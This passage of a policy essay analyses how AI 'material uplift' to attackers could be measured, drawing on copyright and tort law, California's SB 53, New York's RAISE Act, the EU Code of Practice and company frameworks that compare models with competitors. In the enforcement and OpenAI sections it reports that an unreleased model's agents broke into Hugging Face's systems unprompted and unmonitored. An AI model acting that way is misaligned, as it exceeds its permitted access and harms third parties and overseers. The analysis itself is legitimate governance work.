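
An even smaller share can be essential in software. The opinion in *Bell* describes an earlier case in which a company argued that it had copied only 27 of a program's 525,000 lines, or 0.005%. The argument failed because the program couldn't work without the copied part.

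A model that supplies the one step an attacker is missing resembles those 27 lines. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a model raises the chance of completing the last one from 1% to 50%. The table compares two hypothetical attackers, one with a 90% chance of completing each of the other four steps and one with a 20% chance. The average score assumes that graders mark each step according to its chance of success.

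| Invented attacker | Average score without and with AI | Uplift ratio for the score | Chance that the whole attack succeeds, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, but missing one step | 72% and 82% | 1.14 | 0.66% and 33% |
| Weak at every step | 16% and 26% | 1.6 | 0.0016% and 0.08% |

The model raises the skilled attacker's chance of success by 32 percentage points and the weak attacker's by less than a tenth of a point, although the score suggests that it helps the weak attacker more. A 2.8-fold cutoff for the average score would clear the model in both cases. Scoring each step separately, as Amazon did, would show the large improvement in the last step, but evaluators would still need to know how many attackers lack only that step.

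The heart of an attack is harder to identify than the heart of a book. Ford's account of the pardon was the most valuable part of his memoir for nearly every reader, but the most valuable help for an attacker depends on what that attacker can already do.

The Supreme Court also dealt with the argument that the harm would have happened anyway. *Time* magazine had agreed to pay for advance extracts from the memoirs, but after the article appeared it cancelled the deal and withheld $12,500. The appeals court had found no proof that the article caused the cancellation. The Supreme Court held that once the owner shows a reasonable probability that the copying caused the loss, the copier has to prove that the loss would have occurred without the copying. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to show that an attacker who used its model could have carried out the attack without it.

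### What if everyone did it?

A judge deciding whether a use is fair considers four factors: its purpose, the nature of the original work, the amount taken and the effect on the original's market. When assessing the market effect, the judge looks beyond the harm the defendant has done. The Supreme Court held in the Ford case that a use isn't fair if it would harm the potential market for the work should it "become widespread". It quoted a Senate report's warning that minor infringements, "when multiplied many times", add up to a major one. In 1994 the Court made clear that judges must weigh this factor with the other three, so it doesn't settle a case by itself.

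In the poster case, the trial judge ruled for the broadcasters, partly because one comedy episode was unlikely to reduce sales of a $20 poster and Ringgold hadn't claimed to have lost any licensing work. The Second Circuit said that a lack of specific losses doesn't prove that the potential market is unharmed. Ringgold had earned $31,500 from licensing her art in 1995. If every producer could decorate sets with such art for free, that income would be at risk, even though no single programme would noticeably reduce it. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to reconsider fair use.

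A judge in a copyright case can ask this question without knowing what anybody else has done, because the judge only has to imagine the defendant's conduct repeated. The planners in the Ashdown Forest case, by contrast, needed the neighbouring council's traffic forecast before they could add it to their own.

But courts ask about the effect of widespread copying only when the copying before them is above the de minimis threshold. The Second Circuit explained that de minimis copying isn't infringement, so a judge has no reason to go on to fair use, where that question arises. This order makes sense if copying below the threshold takes nothing of value. Using it for AI would be a mistake, because the models just below a cutoff are the ones whose combined effect an evaluator most needs to consider.

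### One book in a training set

AI companies train language models on so many books and articles that each author's contribution looks tiny. In an empirical study of the de minimis defence, Silbey and Zyontz write that whether AI systems make trivial copies or cause substantial harm "could make or break the technology".

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, authors sued Meta in the Northern District of California for training its Llama models on their books without permission. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case (*Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, 2025), Meta had tried to license books, found it harder than expected and downloaded them from pirate libraries.

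Meta argued, as part of its defence, that any single book was almost worthless to it. Vincent, who writes about the value of training data, quotes a *Vanity Fair* article about an expert witness for Meta, who estimated that one book changed a model's benchmark performance by less than 0.06%, "a meaningless change no different from noise".

This argument couldn't make the copying de minimis, because Meta had copied whole books, and courts compare the amount taken with the author's work rather than the copier's. It was more relevant to fair use, because it suggested that authors had lost little by not selling Meta a licence.

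Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure what the books were worth together. If each of 1,000 books raised a model's score by 0.03%, half the reported limit, and the gains compounded without overlapping, the score would rise by 35%. Real gains overlap, which could make the total much smaller. But overlap can also make each book look less valuable than it is. Removing one detective novel from a training set with a thousand others will barely change the model, while removing all of them might make it much worse at writing detective stories. Meta's staff valued the collection, and the Authors Guild quotes an employee who described books as the "best resources we can think of".

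Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim on 25 June 2025, after considering three kinds of harm to the market for the authors' books. Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes why the first two failed. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books for its users, but it produced only minuscule portions even when people manipulated it. The second was lost fees for licensing the books as training data, but the judge held that the law didn't entitle the authors to that market. Courts are wary of such claims because they can be circular, since a copier owes a fee only if the copying was unlawful.

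The third kind was market dilution. People could use Llama to produce huge numbers of books that compete with the originals without copying any passage from them. Chhabria thought this argument was much stronger, but the authors had presented too little evidence for it. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), any meaningful evidence of dilution would have allowed their claim to proceed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) notes the judge's remark that dilution would probably make training on copyrighted books unlawful in most cases. That remark isn't binding because it wasn't needed for the decision.

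Two days earlier, Judge William Alsup had also found training to be fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. *Fair Use and AI Training* (Levi, Chiruvolu et al., 2025) reports that both judges considered training highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from the original one. But Alsup had compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and Chhabria called this comparison "inapt". He objected that one person could use a trained model to generate "countless competing works" in a tiny fraction of the usual time (quoted in Publishers Weekly, *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*).

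Neither ruling binds other courts, and both left part of the dispute open. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims in *Bartz* over pirated copies. The June ruling in *Kadrey* didn't resolve whether Meta had unlawfully distributed books while downloading them.

The single-book figure and the dilution argument can both be right. Leaving out one author's novel might not reduce the flood of competing books at all, even if training on millions of novels made the flood possible. Asking about widespread conduct allowed the judge to take the combined harm seriously, but the authors' defeat shows that someone must still provide evidence of how large that harm is likely to be.

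### Applying the tests to uplift

The audience test has no obvious counterpart in uplift. Asking experts to guess which attack plans people had written with AI would reveal little about danger, because experts might recognise a chatbot's style in a plan it hadn't improved, or miss a crucial correction that the attacker had rewritten in his own words. Recognition works in copyright because the harm depends on what audiences notice and buy, whereas the harm from an attack depends on whether it succeeds.

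Copyright's question about widespread conduct also applies to AI systems. An evaluator would ask how much risk there would be if every comparable developer released a model with the same capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic already asks a similar question in its February 2026 risk report.

Comparing one developer with its competitors can greatly understate the risk they create together. Suppose that ten developers offer equally capable models, so an attacker who can use one gains nothing from a second. Each developer's filter has an independent 10% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can exploit. The attacker's chance of getting help is 10% with one developer but 65% with ten, because only one filter has to fail. Yet each of the ten could truthfully claim that it adds only about 4 percentage points to the risk already created by the other nine.

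The result depends heavily on how the evaluator describes the conduct. "Releasing a model that can explain chemistry" covers nearly every chatbot, and a rule against it would sacrifice many benefits. "Releasing a model that gives this much uplift with filters this weak" is narrower, and developers could avoid it by improving the filters. Fair use partly avoids this problem because judges also consider the purpose of the copying, so harm from widespread use doesn't automatically outweigh everything else. An evaluator would similarly have to weigh the total risk against the models' benefits or compare it with a government limit.

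The evaluator also has to decide how many similar releases by other developers to consider, because almost any contribution looks dangerous when multiplied by a million. The Second Circuit faced a similar problem with lost licence fees, since an artist can always imagine another buyer. It counts only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. Few companies can train the most capable models, so an evaluator might reasonably consider ten or twenty similar releases. The number should be higher if a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can release a modified version.

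## AI safety statutes: what counts as a material contribution

Lawmakers have begun to write cutoffs for AI's contribution to mass harm into statutes, so far mostly in words instead of numbers. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

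For weapons, the incident must involve the model "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. This describes the quality of the help, which can differ from how much it adds. In Amazon's trial, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four weapons domains but material uplift in only one. Patient help at an undergraduate level might let many novices carry out plans that would otherwise fail, yet still fall outside the definition.

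### Two undefined uses of "material"

The word "material" limits both the risk and the contribution, and SB 53 doesn't define it for either. If every attacker uses the hypothetical model with 1.1-fold uplift, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1.1%, compared with 1% without AI. If a model contributes materially only when it turns a failure into a success, the relevant risk is 0.1% a year. If giving the attacker real help is enough, the relevant risk is up to 1.1% a year, or up to eleven times as high. Under either reading, someone would still have to decide whether a risk of that size is material.

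The developer makes both decisions first. It must describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law sets no minimum standard for them, so a developer can comply by choosing a lenient threshold and keeping to it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers, but it isn't required to do the same for the definition of catastrophic risk.

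One provision could discourage careless claims of negligible uplift. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable. If a company announces "no meaningful uplift" after a trial with eight people in each group, a court could find the claim unreasonable even if the company sincerely believed it.

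### Information that is already public

SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can already find "in a substantially similar form" from a public source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot). A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's model provides similar information. By contrast, export law's foreign availability procedure helps an exporter that can identify a rival supplier, and under its own policy Meta considers whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

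The exclusion may have a loophole. If somebody posts a chatbot's answers on a website, the website is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the developer could cite its own model's answers as public information.

SB 53 also sets no date for judging what is public. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, and in June a journal publishes a method that the model could already explain. On one reading, the risk from that explanation counted until June and then stopped counting. The baseline would then move, making the same answer easier to excuse as dangerous information accumulates online. Anthropic's fixed baseline of 2023 tools would avoid this, but the law does not require one.

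"Substantially similar form" is probably the most important phrase in the exclusion. A model might assemble 50 facts from 50 papers into one plan, or work out why a particular experiment failed. Even if each fact is public, the plan or the diagnosis may not be available anywhere in a substantially similar form. The exclusion is also limited to information, so it shouldn't apply when a model does the work itself, for instance by designing something new.

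Uplift trials don't quite match SB 53's exclusion for information that is publicly available from sources other than foundation models. Ordinary search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so a control group that uses a search engine is getting help from a foundation model. To make the comparison SB 53 defines, researchers would have to remove those summaries.

### How New York adopted California's wording

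New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally had a different test. The version legislators first passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered harm "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's model. If a human attacker did the harm, the Act covered it only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in the harm, the attack was foreseeable as "a probable consequence" of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the attack by reasonable means.

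These conditions come from tort law, the law on compensation for injuries. They made "materially enabled" more specific, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the "probable consequence" test as narrower than California's. Read literally, the test would exclude nearly all catastrophic misuse, because an attack with a 1% chance of happening each year isn't probable.

New York's governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless lawmakers replaced its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). After a compromise, she signed the amended act in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), matches California's almost word for word, including the exclusion for public information.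 The amended act also omits the earlier ban on deploying a model that creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

Both states changed how they treat harm spread over several incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the earlier California draft.

| Text | Required link to the harm | Deaths or serious injuries | Limit to one incident |
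|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | Materially contribute | More than 100 | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted | Materially contribute | More than 50 | A single incident |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Caused or materially enabled | 100 or more | None stated |
| RAISE Act as amended | Materially contribute | More than 50 | A single incident |

Suppose a group uses a model to plan ten chemical attacks that each kill 20 people. California's earlier draft would probably have treated the attacks as one scheme and counted all 200 deaths together. Under both current laws, each attack is arguably a separate incident, and none reaches 51 deaths. If ten unrelated groups carried out the attacks, even the earlier draft would probably not have covered them. An epidemic that starts from one release should count as a single incident, so the single-incident limit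 matters most for smaller attacks that AI makes more common.

New York is more likely than California to clarify its definition, because it is creating an office to run the law that may adopt rules, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A bill introduced in May (New York State Senate, 2026) would also require the office to set minimum standards for developers' plans by July 2028.

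In June 2026, the Illinois legislature sent the governor a bill with a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill also adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Auditors can check whether a company followed its own plan, but they will have no legal definition of "material" to check the plan against.

### Europe's "similarly safe or safer" models

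The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lets a developer skip some checks on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the European Commission published the chapter in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, so in practice it is usually one of the developer's own.

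The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference, "within a negligible margin of error", on quick tests of both general and dangerous capabilities.
- No known difference, including in safeguards, could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluators and no six-monthly update to its safety report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that releases three models of different sizes together. If the company shows that the largest is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, those two need little extra work.

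This comparison is sensible because the reference model has to be acceptably safe. The code uses comparison less carefully in its rules on protecting models from theft. It drops its security requirements for any model less capable than one whose weights are public, whether or not that public model is safe. The reasoning resembles that behind the open-model exemption in the abandoned American export rule.

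The code also allows "minor increases" in capability that cause "no material increase" in risk, but it doesn't define either phrase. Quick tests can't detect small differences in capability. If two models each answer about 70% of 200 questions correctly, a gap of up to nine percentage points could be due to chance. The code partly corrects for this by requiring a wider safety margin when measurements are uncertain, so a noisy test should make it harder for a model to qualify.

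Small increases could still accumulate if each model served as the reference for the next. Five successive 2% improvements compound to more than 10%. The requirement for a full assessment of the reference seems intended to prevent this, but the code doesn't explicitly bar developers from using a model that hasn't undergone every check as a reference. If a reference later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the missing checks.

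Developers apply these conditions themselves and justify the result to the EU's AI Office. They must also define measurable risk levels and explain why their cutoffs keep risk acceptable, which is more than California requires. The code has no exclusion for public information. It also isn't limited to harm from a single incident, so a developer should count harm spread over many attacks when estimating a model's risk.

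### Enforcement in 2026

California's enforcement has so far focused on questions other than material contribution. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a watchdog's allegation that OpenAI hadn't published risk assessments it had promised. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed the company later that month (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

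California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November over incidents that included a cyberattack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The agents acted without an attacker's instructions, so a court could decide the case without ruling on how much help to an attacker is material. If a court does have to interpret "material", it will probably look to tort law, where judges have argued about the word for decades.

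### What "material" means in tort law

The usual test, whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct, fails when each of several causes was enough to produce the harm. Suppose two campers carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a cabin that either fire would have destroyed. The cabin would have burned without the first camper's fire, and also without the second's, so the but-for test would excuse both.

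The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, therefore treats both fires as causes. It does the same for acts that are neither necessary nor sufficient alone. For example, if three people lean on a car and push it off a cliff when any two would have been enough, all three are responsible.

Section 36 makes an exception for anyone whose conduct was only a "trivial contribution" to such a group of causes. Someone who drops a lit match into the merged fires wouldn't be liable for the cabin. The exception applies only when the harm would have happened anyway, so a contribution that was necessary for the harm isn't trivial, however small it was.

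In English law, a small contribution to harm can count as "material". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease from dust that came from two kinds of machine. His employer was at fault for only one of them, which produced the smaller share of the dust. The House of Lords held the employer liable, and Lord Reid explained that any contribution too large to be de minimis is material. AI companies use "material uplift" to mean a much larger contribution. American courts needn't follow an English case, but they may not adopt the companies' meaning either.

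### Two large doses of asbestos and a small one

Asbestos cases show which contributions to harm courts treat as causes, because many workers breathed fibres from several companies' products over decades. Some plaintiffs' experts argued that every exposure adds to the total dose, so every company whose product released fibres is a cause.

Many courts rejected the theory that every asbestos fibre a person breathes counts as a cause of their disease. In *Borg-Warner v. Flores* (2007), the Texas Supreme Court held that a brake mechanic could not prove causation just by showing that he had breathed "some" fibres from the defendant's product. Everyone breathes a little asbestos from ordinary air, so the theory would make almost any source of asbestos a cause.

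A court can reject the every-exposure theory and still hold a minor contributor liable. In *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was a substantial factor in the total dose, and so in the risk of cancer, without proving which fibres started the tumour. The contribution must only be more than "negligible or theoretical", and the court upheld a verdict that assigned the company 1.2% of the fault. In *Rost v. Ford* (2016), Pennsylvania's highest court, which had also rejected the every-exposure theory, upheld a verdict over a few months of exposure at a garage, although the man had worked around asbestos for years elsewhere.

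As an invented example, suppose a disease develops once a worker's total dose passes 10 units, and he inhaled fibres from three companies' products.

| Company | Dose | Share of total | Would he be healthy without this dose? | Likely result under the Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 55% | No | Liable |
| B | 12 | 44% | No | Liable |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2% | No | Excused as trivial |

The but-for test would excuse all three. Assuming all three were negligent, the Restatement holds A and B responsible and excuses C. But if A's dose had been 6 and B's 3.98, C's tiny dose would have raised the total past 10, to 10.03, and Section 36 would no longer excuse C. In practice, nobody can measure doses from decades ago that precisely, so C would probably escape liability for lack of proof.

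### An attacker who used two models

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who gets help from two companies' models. In the table below, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.2% without AI to 0.56% with both models.

| Invented case | Chance with only A | Chance with only B | What B adds if he already has A | Likely causes if AI's help made the attack succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models supply the same missing step | 0.56% | 0.56% | Nothing | A and B |
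| Each supplies a different essential step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.36 points | A and B |
| A supplies the step and B tidies up the wording | 0.56% | 0.2% | Nothing | A |

Testing what B adds to A gives the same result in the first and third cases, although tort law would treat B very differently. In the second case, testing each model alone would show no uplift from either. Evaluators would have to test the models both alone and together to tell the cases apart.

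If an attacker used only AI system A, its developer might argue that the attacker could just as easily have used system B. Courts are generally unsympathetic to this kind of argument. If one person poisons a victim and another shoots him before the poison works, the shooter caused the death. But because the attacker committed the crime, the developer's liability would also depend on whether it had been negligent and whether the attack was foreseeable.

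Tort law does have one numerical threshold. In *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court said that an asbestos plaintiff who relies on statistical evidence should show that the defendant's product more than doubled his risk. If a product exactly doubles the risk, half of the exposed people who fall ill would have fallen ill anyway. If it more than doubles the risk, it is more likely than not to have caused a particular person's illness. The court added that doubling the risk might not be enough if another source had raised it thousands of times over.

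This standard would set the cutoff at 2-fold uplift if applied to attackers' real success rates, because at that level half of the successful attacks by people who used the model would have failed without it. That share is about 64% at 2.8-fold uplift and 9% at 1.1-fold uplift.

Doubling is a reasonable standard for deciding who should pay for an injury that has already happened, but it would be a poor definition of "materially contribute" in SB 53, which is about preventing attacks. Using the invented figures from earlier, a model with 1.9-fold uplift would add 900 expected deaths a year. Roughly 47% of successful attacks would have failed without the model, but nobody could show that any particular attack was more likely than not to be one of them.

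## Company policies that compare a model with its competitors

California's law doesn't let a developer excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's, but several companies' policies leave room for that argument. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks that thirteen AI organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models. The reasoning is that a company adds little to the total risk by relaxing its safeguards if attackers can already get the same help from a rival.

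### How a baseline can make uplift zero

Suppose a company releases a model that gives attackers a 0.56% chance of success. As in the earlier invented examples, attackers make five attempts a year and each success kills 100,000 people. The model's uplift depends on what the company assumes attackers would use without it.

| What attackers would otherwise have | Chance of success with that | Uplift ratio of the new model | Added expected deaths a year |
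|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 0.20% | 2.8 | 1,800 |
| Best AI models of 2023 | 0.25% | 2.2 | 1,550 |
| Best open-weight model today | 0.50% | 1.1 | 300 |
| A rival's equally capable model, without filters | 0.56% | 1 | 0 |

The new model is the same in every row. Its uplift in the last row is zero by definition, because the company compares it with an equally capable competitor. If both developers later released models that gave attackers a 5% chance of success, attacks would cause 25,000 expected deaths a year, and the uplift in the last row would still be zero.

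A fixed baseline shows how much more dangerous attackers have become since a certain date, whoever is responsible. This helps a government decide whether AI needs stricter rules, but it overstates what one company can prevent. If the company withheld its model, attackers could still use the rival's, and all 1,800 deaths would still happen. A moving baseline is better for estimating what a single release changes, but it can't show whether the help attackers already have is acceptable.

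Williams and colleagues use the same four types of baseline as Ziosi and colleagues, and draw on a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen, *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, for comparisons with an earlier date. Baselines based on human performance or a past date stay roughly fixed, while those based on the company's previous model or a competitor's model change with each release. An evaluation without a proper baseline can't support a claim of either kind of negligible uplift. This fault is common, according to the 2026 open-weight framework.

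### 2021 and 2023

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI tracks a danger only if people couldn't have caused the harm in the same way, at the same scale or cost, with older tools (such as those available in 2021) and no advanced AI. It therefore can't stop tracking a danger just because every rival's chatbot now creates it too.

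Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, sets its threshold for novel weapons by whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold for known weapons does not specify a baseline date.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between these two dates. OpenAI's baseline therefore counts as uplift nearly everything that chatbots have contributed, while Anthropic's leaves out whatever the 2023 models could already do. In the table, the uplift measured from the two baselines differs by 250 deaths a year.

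OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps 2021 as the comparison date for the middle of its three tiers of weapons risk. The lowest tier, for models that offer "minimal advantage" over public information or search engines, has no date. Search engines now include AI-generated answers, so a model could fall in the lowest tier when compared with today's search engines and in the middle tier when compared with those of 2021. OpenAI would presumably apply the higher tier, but adding the date to the lowest tier would remove the doubt.

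### Six clauses about other models

The six companies use similar adjectives, but they compare their models with others at different stages of a decision. The table gives the policy versions that Williams and colleagues reviewed.

| Company | Wording | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material" uplift beyond public research or "existing tools" | Whether the model counts as dangerous |
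| Meta | would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Whether the model counts as dangerous |
| Microsoft | uplift "over and above currently available tools", including open-weight models | Whether the model counts as dangerous |
| Google DeepMind | not "meaningfully different" from public models with weaker security | How well to protect the model from theft |
| OpenAI | does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | Whether to relax safeguards on a dangerous model |
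| Anthropic (2025) | its added risk would be "small" | Whether to relax safeguards on a dangerous model |

The stage at which a company compares its model with competitors' models matters more than the adjective in its policy. OpenAI's clause applies only after a model has crossed a danger threshold, and OpenAI must announce that it is relaxing its safeguards. At Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the comparison helps decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. If a model seems to fall below the threshold only because a competitor's model is just as dangerous, the company may never have to explain itself.

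Meta's test is the hardest for a model to fail. A model is critical only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical under this test. Read literally, the test would even clear a model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 50%, because the attack could have succeeded without it. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

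Microsoft's baseline rises whenever another developer, such as Meta, publishes a stronger open-weight model. Meta considers a model's benefits as well as its risks when it decides how to release anything below its critical threshold. Without either company breaking its policy, Meta could therefore publish a model because its benefits seemed to outweigh its risks, and Microsoft could then find that its own similar model added little risk.

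Amazon's "existing tools" might also include rivals' models, but Amazon's July 2026 trial compared its model with a search engine. This is a stricter test for Amazon, because more of the model's help counts as uplift than if the baseline included rivals' models.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September but kept the clause on theft, along with a statement that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry uses them. That argument is fairly strong for theft, because a thief has little reason to attack a well-guarded company if an equally capable model is easier to steal elsewhere.

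### OpenAI's conditions and a second route

OpenAI sets the most demanding conditions of the six for relaxing safeguards. It must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

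These conditions give OpenAI a lot of discretion. It gives no number for "meaningfully", and it counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, so an increase in attacks that each killed 200 people would not count. It is also easy to stay more protective than a careless rival. If the rival's filter stops 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could weaken its own from 95% to 15% and still satisfy that condition.

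Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke this clause. Before OpenAI releases a dangerous model, its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, judges whether the model's safeguards are good enough. The group considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including any public evidence of rivals' safeguards. A rival's weak filters could therefore make OpenAI's look sufficient in an ordinary review, and OpenAI's duty to announce a change wouldn't apply.

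The clause has not changed since the GovAI review, but it may soon. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another, Astra, seemed close to the highest threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached the threshold.

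### The case for comparing with competitors

If every attacker would switch to a rival's unfiltered model, a $10 million filter would prevent no deaths, and the company could instead spend the money on something that would. Williams and colleagues agree that this reasoning is intuitive in such a case. They add that companies may also worry about falling behind competitors that spend less on safety, although no company says so explicitly in its framework.

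Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 by arguing more broadly that the total risk depends on every developer, so one company's restraint may not reduce it and might even increase it. If careful companies paused while others carried on, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

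The claim that falling behind increases risk needs much more evidence than the claim that a filter is futile. Suppose that attacks using all developers' models cause 2,800 expected deaths a year, and that one careful company could prevent 300 of them by pausing. Continuing reduces the total only if the company's research and influence prevent more than 300 other deaths, or about 11% of the total. That's possible, since a good safety technique can spread to every developer. But nobody has measured the effect, and a company that earns money by continuing isn't a neutral judge of it.

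Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a blog post. As Williams and Freund summarise the reasoning in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could force the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Karnofsky also argues that the strongest level of security against theft isn't currently achievable, and that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely". He acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from the implied promise to pause.

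Anthropic has an incentive to find "no significant uplift", because that finding could let it avoid a pause. This is a strong reason to be cautious about such findings from the company. Williams and Freund point out that the old exception for competitors had the same defect. To use it, Anthropic would have had to argue that it was adding only a little risk, even if that wasn't true.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

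Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The first version, in 2023, had limited this to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

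Anthropic used to make strong promises that it could weaken if competitors were careless. Under the new policy, it makes more modest promises and will strengthen them if its competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. Whatever competitors do, it promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help significantly with chemical or biological weapons. Protection against theft by the most capable states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

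The new policy also uses comparison to raise standards. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it. This resembles the American ozone rule, which requires states to install the cheap controls that others already use. Anthropic's commitment is weaker because it won't necessarily delay a release to match the safeguard.

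Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, sets conditions for arguing that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers:

- Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.
- If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small contribution, it must report what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, and how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.
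- If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. The trust is a body of people without a financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors.

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a risk report and tell the board and the trust afterwards. Williams and Freund say the special approval is necessary whenever a decision is partly based on marginal risk, but version 3.4 requires it in fewer cases. If Anthropic thinks the marginal risk argument played a part but not a major one, it has to publish the analysis but doesn't need the special approval. The policy doesn't define "high" or "major", so the people making the decision have a lot of influence over whether it needs that approval.

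### What a company would have to know

A company can justify relaxing its safeguards only if it is right that a rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own won't meaningfully increase the total risk. If it is 80% confident in each of these three judgments and the possible errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is only 51%.

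Companies have trouble judging even their own models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had no monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. A rival's model is harder to judge because its developer may use different tests, exaggerate the results or keep safeguards confidential, and outsiders may not be able to discover every safeguard by watching how the model behaves. Williams and colleagues add that competitive pressure may bias a company towards overrating its own protections and underrating everyone else's.

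These objections are weaker when the other model has published weights, because anyone can download it, test it thoroughly and see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Microsoft's staff can therefore check the company's explicit comparison with open-weight models.

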